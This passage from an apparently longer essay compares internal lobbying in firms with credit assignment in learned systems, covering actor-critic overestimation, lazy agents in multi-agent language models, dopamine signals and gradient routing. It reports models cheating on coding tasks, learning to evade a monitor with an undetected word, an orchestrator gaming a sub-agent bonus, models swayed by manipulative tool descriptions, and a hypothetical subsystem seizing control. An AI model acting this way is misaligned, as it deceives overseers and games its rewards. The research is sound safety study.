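Some systems train one component on another's estimates. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions and the critic estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring. The critic learns from the actual rewards, but in many versions the actor's loss is the critic's estimate with the sign reversed, so training adjusts the actor to maximize that estimate.

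Suppose two actions are both worth 5, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the actor takes whichever action has the higher estimate. At least one of the two estimates is too high three times out of four, so the estimate for the chosen action averages 5.5. With ten such actions it averages almost 6. The critic then uses this figure to work out what the previous step was worth, so the error spreads to earlier steps.

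*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) showed that this overestimation occurs in actor-critic learning. The accumulated error can give an arbitrarily bad situation a high estimate, and the actor then learns to reach it. The paper introduced an algorithm called TD3, which trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates as the target for both. TD3 also updates the actor less often and adds random noise to the actions used to train the critics. The noise gives neighbouring actions similar estimates, which flattens narrow peaks that the actor would otherwise exploit. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on TD3, partly for this reason.

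The remedy introduces a bias toward underestimation. If the second critic in the example makes independent errors of the same size, the lower of the two estimates for the chosen action averages 4.75, so an overestimate of 0.5 becomes an underestimate of 0.25. *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats underestimation as a problem to fix in its own right.

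Underestimates can also last longer than overestimates. When the critic overestimates an action, the actor tries it, and the disappointing reward corrects the critic. When the critic underestimates an action, the actor avoids it, so no reward corrects the error, as when the exaggerated danger kept the delivery robot out of the left corridor.

This credit is inaccurate, and it comes closer to lobbying than routing does, because the actor's score can rise while the system's reward falls. Still, the actor only finds mistakes that the critic has already made, whereas Eurisko's H59 changed the records. An actor would be doing something similar if its choices preserved critic mistakes that raised its own score, for instance by avoiding every situation that would expose them. In the ordinary case, the system loses the reward from the actions the actor passes up, plus whatever it loses through the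 extra caution.

### Teammates that stop contributing

Several learners can also share one reward, and one of them may then end up doing almost nothing. Researchers have long known about this problem and call such a learner a lazy agent. The ordinary economic explanation of shirking is that it saves the employee effort. That explanation usually does not apply to a trained model, because its loss includes no penalty for effort.

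Another possible explanation comes from the formula for the average update. Suppose a worker's careful reply raises a team's success rate from 40 to 70 percent while the planner is still poor. With *p* at one-half, the average update towards careful replies is ¼ × 0.3 = 0.075. Later the planner solves most problems by itself, and a careful reply raises the success rate only from 87 to 90 percent, so the average update falls to 0.0075. If the noise stays about the same, the worker needs about a hundred times as many attempts to learn that careful replies help.

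Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in language models that work in pairs. One agent plans and monitors progress, and the other carries out the steps. Both agents share the same parameters but get different instructions, so this is nearly a division of labour inside one network. The pair is rewarded only for the final answer, and every turn gets the same credit.

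The researchers measured each step's influence by blocking the model's attention to it and recording how much the next step changed. Before training, both agents had a substantial effect. During training, the second agent's influence rose slightly and then fell towards zero. That agent often just copied or summarized the plan, or left its reply blank. On one standard set of mathematics problems, the trained pair scored 74.4 percent, slightly below the untrained pair's 75.0.

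Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides the update for each attempt by its number of turns. Suppose two correct answers each earn a credit of 0.75, one after two turns and one after six. Each turn of the short answer gets 0.375, and each turn of the long one gets 0.125. Early in training, attempts with a lazy agent had fewer turns, so the formula reinforced each turn of their correct answers more strongly.

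Among wrong answers, the formula penalises each turn of a short attempt more than each turn of a long one, although the paper argues that it favours short attempts here too. With a credit of −0.25, each turn of the short attempt gets −0.125 and each turn of the long one gets about −0.04. The paper's explanation therefore works only where correct answers dominate the updates.

Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. The researchers also gave each step credit for its effect on the next one, and trained the second agent to discard its earlier work and start again when that would help. The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

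| | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| **Single agent, trained** | 55.1 | 58.1 |
| **Pair, untrained** | 50.2 | 55.4 |
| **Pair, trained on shared credit** | 52.0 | 57.2 |
| **Pair, trained on revised credit** | 58.4 | 62.5 |

Training on shared credit improved the pair on average, but the pair still did worse than a single agent. Some of the benchmarks are small. On one of them, restoring the division lowered the smaller model's score from 20 to 13.3 percent, a difference of two problems out of 30.

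Rewarding a step for its effect on the next one is a slightly worrying remedy, since a misleading step can have as large an effect as a helpful one. The reward for the final answer presumably limits this risk. The laziness itself is a result of inaccurate credit. The idle agent does not distort anyone's decision, but the team loses the second opinion it was built to have.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding among several recurring failures in such teams. It also describes a failure much closer to an influence activity, which arises in systems that give the agent in charge a bonus reward for making its sub-agents work in parallel. If the reward is 1 for solving the task plus 0.1 for each sub-agent, an agent that could solve the task alone gets 1.3 by starting three sub-agents that do nothing useful. It uses the team's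 computing power to raise its own score, and training then strengthens the habit. But this incentive comes from a badly chosen bonus, and would not have arisen under a single loss that measured the whole team's performance and penalized computing use.

### How widely the brain broadcasts its teaching signal

The brain's best-studied teaching signal is dopamine. On the standard account, dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, which is the reward an animal got minus the reward it expected. Much of the dopamine goes to the striatum, a deep brain region that helps select actions, and changes the strength of connections there. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* describes the traditional view, in which dopamine neurons broadcast one uniform signal to many circuits.

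Broadcasting the same reward to every component would not necessarily assign credit badly. The idle component in the derivation received the same reward as the others, but its average update was zero because the rule compared its firing with its usual rate. If connections in the brain grew stronger just for being active when dopamine arrived, the brain would be closer to Holland's equal sharing. In either case, credit would be very noisy, because each connection has a tiny effect on a signal that depends on all the others.

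Some evidence points to a common signal. Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), in *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons*, recorded from three regions of the striatum while mice made decisions. They were surprised to find similar dopamine activity in all three. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, researchers stimulated striatal cells in three regions, and the dopamine response had the same two-part shape in each, as the standard account predicts. Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, reports that such evidence has strengthened the account after some years of scrutiny.

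But regions that do the same calculation can still get different credit if they start from different information. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, trained 40 mice to turn a wheel according to whether a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen. Thirty of them reached at least 70 percent accuracy. Some learned to respond to both sides. Others learned about one side only and made the opposite choice whenever the pattern didn't appear there, which works just as well. In the dorsolateral striatum, dopamine rose when the pattern appeared on a side the mouse was using, but hardly at all when it appeared on a side the mouse ignored.

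The researchers then triggered dopamine release there after wrong choices, in five mice that used one side. The mice became less accurate when the pattern appeared on the side they used, but their choices did not change on trials with no pattern. Water drops after wrong choices, by contrast, affected every kind of trial. So the mice learned from this dopamine about the pattern they were using, and not about everything that had led to the choice.

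A model with one overall prediction error could reproduce how the mice learned, but not the effects of the stimulation. The model that fitted both had three losses: one for the overall prediction of reward, one for the prediction of the pathway for visual patterns, and one for the prediction of the pathway for everything that stayed constant.

When pathways have separate losses, reducing each pathway's error can increase the overall error. Suppose the reward is 1 and each pathway predicts 0.6. The overall prediction is 1.2, which is too high by 0.2, but each pathway's own prediction is too low by 0.4, so both predictions increase. In the model, an earlier layer that learns from the overall error has to correct the excess. The pathways are competing, but neither can reduce its own loss by misleading another part. The competition probably did little harm to the mice's performance, since those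 that used one side became about as accurate as the others. The stimulation is good evidence for a divided signal, but the number of losses comes from the model.

Other work also counts against a uniform broadcast. Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026), in *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, found that dopamine in the striatum mostly followed the prediction error, while in the medial prefrontal cortex and part of the amygdala it depended more on stimulus intensity. McGregor, Yee and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct forms of dopamine transmission control locomotion and learning*, distinguish dopamine that spreads through the tissue from dopamine that acts at close range. When they eliminated the diffuse kind, mice moved less, but the close-range kind was enough for learning. Noradrenaline also carries prediction errors, but each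 neuron that releases it mostly serves only some brain regions, according to *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons*.

Some dopamine signals may not be teaching signals. *Striatum-wide dopamine encodes trajectory errors separated from value* describes dopamine responses that depend on whether a mouse is heading towards its goal. According to Technology Networks, the researchers do not yet know whether these responses support learning, steering or both.

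The clearest departure from a single loss is a teaching signal that does not depend on reward. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go left or right depending on the pitch of a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine followed the difference between the action a mouse took and the action its past behaviour predicted. Unexpectedly large or small rewards did not significantly change this dopamine response. When the researchers stimulated dopamine there as mice made a particular choice, the mice gradually became more likely to repeat that choice.

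A system that learns only from this signal strengthens whatever the animal already does. In the researchers' model, such a system never learned the task because it began with random choices and kept repeating them. When paired with a second system that learned from reward, it sped up learning once the choices had become fairly consistent. Consistent with the model, silencing cells in the tail of the striatum in mice had no significant effect early in training, but a steadily growing one after accuracy passed about 65 percent.

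A shard needs reward to grow, but a habit needs only repetition, so it can gain strength whenever it controls behavior. This still isn't lobbying, because the habit does not mislead the system that learns from reward, and that system determined which action became a habit. The animal acts faster and more consistently while its surroundings stay the same. It adapts more slowly when the rewards change, because the signal that maintains the habit does not change when the action stops being rewarded.

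## Can a mind's controller commit to rules, and what do the rules cost?

A habit can hurt an animal when it persists after rewards change, but firms could sometimes benefit from similar rigidity. A manager who promises to ignore lobbying will want to break the promise once the lobbying reveals something useful. If the controller in a brain or network could not break its rules, it could follow ones that made lobbying pointless, even among parts with conflicting interests. The only remaining influence costs would be the drawbacks of those rules.

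### Fixed weights and fixed rules

Programmers usually stop training a network before they put it to use. Its parameters, or weights, then stay fixed, so they determine in advance how the controller will respond to any signal. Suppose training has produced a controller that gives each job to the component with the best record and ignores every component's rating of itself. If a self-rating later contains information that justifies an exception, a manager would make one, but this controller cannot reconsider. Training also scored the controller on the results of the whole system, so it should have replaced a rule that caused a lot of waste with one that did not.

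The weakness in this argument is that fixed weights can encode a planning procedure. A controller might use every report it has to simulate the outcome of each option, then take the best one. Training sets this rule, but the same rule causes the manager's problem. Any effort the components put into slanting their reports has already been made when the simulation starts, so the controller does not weigh it when choosing.

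A controller that keeps learning has a similar problem, because it can revise its rule after the reports come in. Brains both plan and keep learning, and people take steps to stop themselves from breaking their own rules. A reader of *reward is not enough*, an essay on why parts of a brain need different rewards, mentions people who freeze their credit cards in blocks of ice, presumably because a resolution not to spend is too easy to revise.

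A fixed rule can still be a bad one. Language models often choose among software tools by reading short descriptions of them. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B on pairs of identical tools. One description in each pair had an extra sentence with a claim that the tool was the most effective one and an instruction to use it whenever possible. Both models used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. Their weights were fixed, so they were in effect committed to a rule that favored tools described this way. The tools came from outside the models, but a controller that picks among its own components could have the same weakness.

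### How much weight to give a report

A controller rarely has to choose between believing a report and ignoring it. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how heavily a decision-maker should rely on data that other people can inflate. In their model, a component with a true need *η* reports

x = η + mβγ,

where *β* is how strongly the controller's decision depends on the report, *γ* is the component's knack for inflating and *m* is how easy inflating is. The controller then allocates βx plus a constant. The constant cancels the average inflation, but components differ in their knack for it, so the controller can't tell one with a large need from one that is good at exaggerating.

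Suppose true needs have a variance of 1, *mγ* has a variance of 2, and the two are unrelated. The average squared error is then (1 − β)² + 2β⁴.

| Reliance on reports, *β* | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| **1 (full reliance)** | 2.00 |
| **0 (ignores reports)** | 1.00 |
| **0.59 (keeps refitting its rule)** | 0.41 |
| **0.5 (commits to the best rule)** | 0.375 |

The best rule, a reliance of 0.5, is hard to keep. Once the components have adapted to it, their reports are fairly honest, and a reliance of 0.67 would fit the data better. Switching would cut the error to 0.33, but only until the components responded by inflating their reports more. A controller that keeps refitting swings up and down and eventually settles at 0.59, where refitting no longer changes its reliance. Frankel and Kartik prove more generally that a decision-maker who can commit should rely on such data less than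 one who keeps refitting.

This matters for the argument from fixed weights, because gradient descent resembles refitting. Each slope treats the other parameters as fixed, so it leaves out the extra inflation that greater reliance would provoke. If the components had interests of their own, training would tend towards 0.59, and freezing the weights would then lock in 0.59. (With a single shared loss, no component would gain by inflating, and full reliance would be right.)

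Reaching 0.5 requires a process that judges each rule after the components have adapted to it. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the side that learns more slowly can lead, provided it takes the other side's reaction into account. If spammers rewrite their emails once a week and the filter retrains every few hours, the spammers can choose emails according to how the filter will react. If the filter instead stays in place for months, the spammers have to react to it.

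A brain's slow habit system may be better able to commit than its quick planner, though nobody has tested this. But in one standard prediction problem, Zrnic and colleagues prove that both sides do better when the decision-maker moves second instead of committing first.

### Powell's closed door

The most rigid rule is to ignore a signal altogether. Powell uses a model with two managers, L and R, to explain when that is worth doing. They have two decisions to make about a situation *s* that neither can observe. Each wants both decisions to equal *s* plus a personal bias, and the gap between their biases is Δ. They first agree on who will control which decision. Each then lobbies in secret to shift a signal. Both see the signal, and each manager makes the decisions they control. A manager who shifts the signal by *λ* loses λ²/2 in work.

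Manager *j* lobbies by

λⱼ = NⱼαⱼΔφ,

where *Nⱼ* is the number of decisions the other manager controls, *αⱼ* is how much *j* cares about them, and *φ*, between 0 and 1, is how much weight an accurate reader would give the signal. Better information therefore invites more lobbying. The decision-maker correctly subtracts the expected slant, so the only harm is the lost work.

Under a closed-door policy, nobody sees the signal, so lobbying stops, but the managers have to decide using only what they already knew. For example, suppose both managers care equally (each *α* is 1), and *s* and the signal's noise each have a variance of 1, which makes *φ* 0.5.

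| Disagreement, Δ | Lobbying cost if one manager decides everything | Lobbying cost if each controls one decision | Cost of deciding without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| **3** | 4.5 | 2.25 | 1 |

When the managers disagree a little, they should keep the door open. When they disagree a lot, a policy that throws away good information is the cheapest option. Dividing control also helps, because a little lobbying by two people costs less than a lot by one. (If one manager cared much more than the other, giving that manager both decisions would have a benefit that the table leaves out.)

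Powell uses this result to reinterpret surveys in which firms with rigid practices perform badly. Firms with more internal disagreement would do worse anyway, and they also gain the most from rigid rules. An outsider who abolished the rules would make these firms even worse off.

The simplest way to block lobbying in a network is to leave out a connection. Powell's formula suggests that this helps against lobbying only where Δ is above zero, so between components with one shared loss it would just lose information. It might help between parts that training pulls in different directions, such as an actor and its critic. But researchers cannot infer past conflict from a missing connection, since connections take resources to build and run and may be left out for that reason alone.

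An architecture can commit to rules more reliably than a manager can. Powell assumes that managers can stick to a closed-door policy, while conceding that they would always want to drop it at the last minute. He suggests that executives commit in practice by filling their schedules, sitting far from people who want their attention, leaving decisions to sticklers for the rules, or deciding before the useful information arrives. A network's structure can impose some of these limits. A signal with no path to the controller cannot affect it, and a layer that makes a choice early cannot use what later layers compute. These limits hold until further training, or growth in a brain, creates a new path.

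### Keeping beliefs away from goals

A mind cannot block all influence among its parts, because they have to use one another's work. *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) discusses the difficulty this creates. A subsystem needs a simpler goal than the whole agent's, but that goal still has to serve the whole agent. For example, an agent that builds houses should not create a subsystem whose only goal is to build stairs. The part that forms beliefs is especially difficult to handle. Its beliefs have to help the agent reach its goals, but a goal-pursuing part may find it easier to corrupt those beliefs than to succeed, as in the example from *Embedded Agency*.

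*reward is not enough* shows how training could corrupt beliefs without any part scheming. In its example, Ned is camping and wakes to find a huge spider running at him. If his brain then adjusted every connection to make that bad experience less likely, some changes might teach him to check his tent. Others might make him worse at recognizing spiders, since a spider he doesn't notice doesn't frighten him. In Demski's account, which the essay cites, actor-critic systems avoid this by training the part that chooses actions on reward and the part that forms beliefs only on accuracy.

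The separation protects beliefs from wishful thinking, but it also stops the agent from correcting parts that get in its way. The essay's writer describes missing the rest of a walk because he could not overcome his brainstem's alarm at a narrow footbridge, even though he knew it was safe. A part that cares only about accuracy can also do harm. A reader of *Subsystem Alignment* gives the example of a self-driving car that does not know whether hitting a pedestrian at 35 miles per hour is bad or very bad, and that obviously should not run an experiment to find out.

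In the discussion, Garrabrant describes a more extreme failure, which he considers unrealistic. A very powerful belief-forming part might accept a few small errors that persuaded the rest of the agent to give it more control, then use that control to make the world easier to predict. Rohin Shah, another reader, objects that subsystems need not have long-term goals. Someone writing an essay, for example, tries to make it good, but within limited time and by familiar methods. Limits of this kind would reduce the danger without a complete separation. So would a narrow output, because a component that can only choose which items to show a user has few ways to manipulate anything.

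### Confining updates to part of a network

Keeping reward away from beliefs means deciding which parts a training signal may change. Gradient routing lets researchers choose this separately for each training example. In their experiment on number puzzles, Ward and colleagues let flagged cheating train only a disposable set of neurons, which they later deleted.

They froze the original 8-billion-parameter model and trained only the two added sets of neurons, which together were about 0.7 percent of its size. The disposable set learned at double strength from flagged attempts, to keep overall training pressure about the same. The model also practised on separate programming problems with the disposable set switched off, so that the other set would work well alone.

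In this experiment the monitor's verdict never changed the reward, so evading the monitor earned nothing extra. Penalizing flagged answers gives the model a reason to evade it. In one of the researchers' toy experiments, a small model could earn extra reward by adding words such as "actually" or "indeed" to its answers, and the monitor caught every such word except "indeed". Penalizing flagged answers taught the model to add "indeed", for example by saying that a banana is indeed yellow. Gradient routing avoided this, although in the toy experiments it was combined with a mild form of the same penalty. The researchers penalized flagged answers during the practice with the disposable set switched off, which here used the same tasks and made up a fifth of the attempts.

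| Number puzzles | Solved honestly when cheating was impossible | Cheated when it was possible |
|---|---|---|
| **Before this training** | 60.2% | 4.7% |
| **After routing and deletion** | 79.2% | 1.6% |

A penalty eliminated the trick the monitor could detect, but the model then used an undetected one on about 26 percent of attempts. Ward and colleagues also used routing to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter model on coding tasks, half of them solved by cheating. When told to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did, while the model before fine-tuning cheated about 30 percent of the time and one trained without routing about 80 percent. That result comes from a single training run, and when the models were not told to cheat, the one trained without routing solved more tasks honestly than the one trained with it.

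The method often lowers performance on the intended task, and penalties did better in several of the toy experiments. A useful skill may develop in the disposable neurons and be lost when they are deleted. In one version of a sorting task, the model cheated on every attempt, so it had no honest attempts to learn from. Without the extra practice, performance fell almost to zero in two of the six toy tasks, though it hardly changed on the number puzzles. Deletion can also miss some cheating. In an addition task, the model still cheated about 60 percent of the time when the researchers swapped which cheats the monitor could detect.

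Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, measured more directly how much such a boundary reduces performance. They trained a small network on children's stories and gave each of four topics its own module, which they could later switch off. On the remaining topics, the network did as well as an ordinary one that had completed 94 percent of its training. Networks that never saw the excluded topics reached 96 percent, so most of the loss seems to come from keeping the topics apart, whatever the method. Letting training on the four topics update the shared part of the network more often improved performance on those topics but weakened the boundary.

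The boundary may partly maintain itself. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), unlabelled examples still mainly updated the parts meant for them. Ward and colleagues saw no strong separation of this kind in exploratory tests, so the effect may depend on the setting.

This loss resembles Milgrom and Roberts's third category, the harm done by rules that would be foolish if influence were not a problem. Nobody would keep useful examples out of the main network, or delete neurons that had learned something, unless they had a behaviour to contain. But the cheating model gains at its trainers' expense, like a firm that misleads its regulator, and Roland and colleagues want to stop users from misusing what a model knows. Neither case involves one component gaining at the expense of its network, so the measured losses are not influence costs, though they help estimate the loss that a boundary inside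 a network might cause.

The two designs also differ in how firmly they commit. Deleted neurons no longer affect anything, but Roland and colleagues intend their modules for trusted users, so somebody has to decide who is trusted, and that person can be lobbied.

### Which of a firm's remedies carry over

Many of the methods that firms use against lobbying have rough counterparts in learned minds.

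| Remedy in a firm | Counterpart in a mind | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed doors** | Missing connections, blocked updates | Useful signals |
| **Fixed budgets** | Resource caps, balancing terms for experts | Extra resources where they would do most good |
| **Deciding early** | Habits, choices made in early layers | Information that arrives late |
| **Records that staff cannot edit** | Protected code, as in Eurisko | Useful changes to the protected part |
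| **Outside advice** | A second critic | Good options that the cautious estimate rules out |
| **Profit sharing** | One loss for every component | Training suited to each part's job |

The loss in the last row is easiest to see in a young songbird. *reward is not enough* notes that the part of the bird's brain that controls singing should get more reward when the song sounds better. The part that decides how to spend the day should get more reward for practicing when the song sounds worse. One shared signal cannot do both, and the bird's brain appears to use two. Separate signals let each part learn its job, but they also allow the parts to work against each other.

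Remedies that depend on what people expect work poorly in a learned mind. A threat of dismissal works because an employee can foresee it, but gradient descent changes a component without warning. Powell suggests that managers who expect to keep working together may restrain themselves, but gradient descent keeps no record of past cooperation to reward.

An ordinary network has no counterpart to pay. A firm can compensate a division head for losing a project, which gives her less reason to fight the decision because she can spend the money on something else. The agents in Hayek, the artificial economy, did have money, but they could spend it only on the right to act, so paying a losing agent would only have given it more influence over later decisions. Brocas and Carrillo's rule that a treat must come with an hour of work discourages false claims by attaching a burden to getting one's way,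 but it doesn't compensate the losing system.
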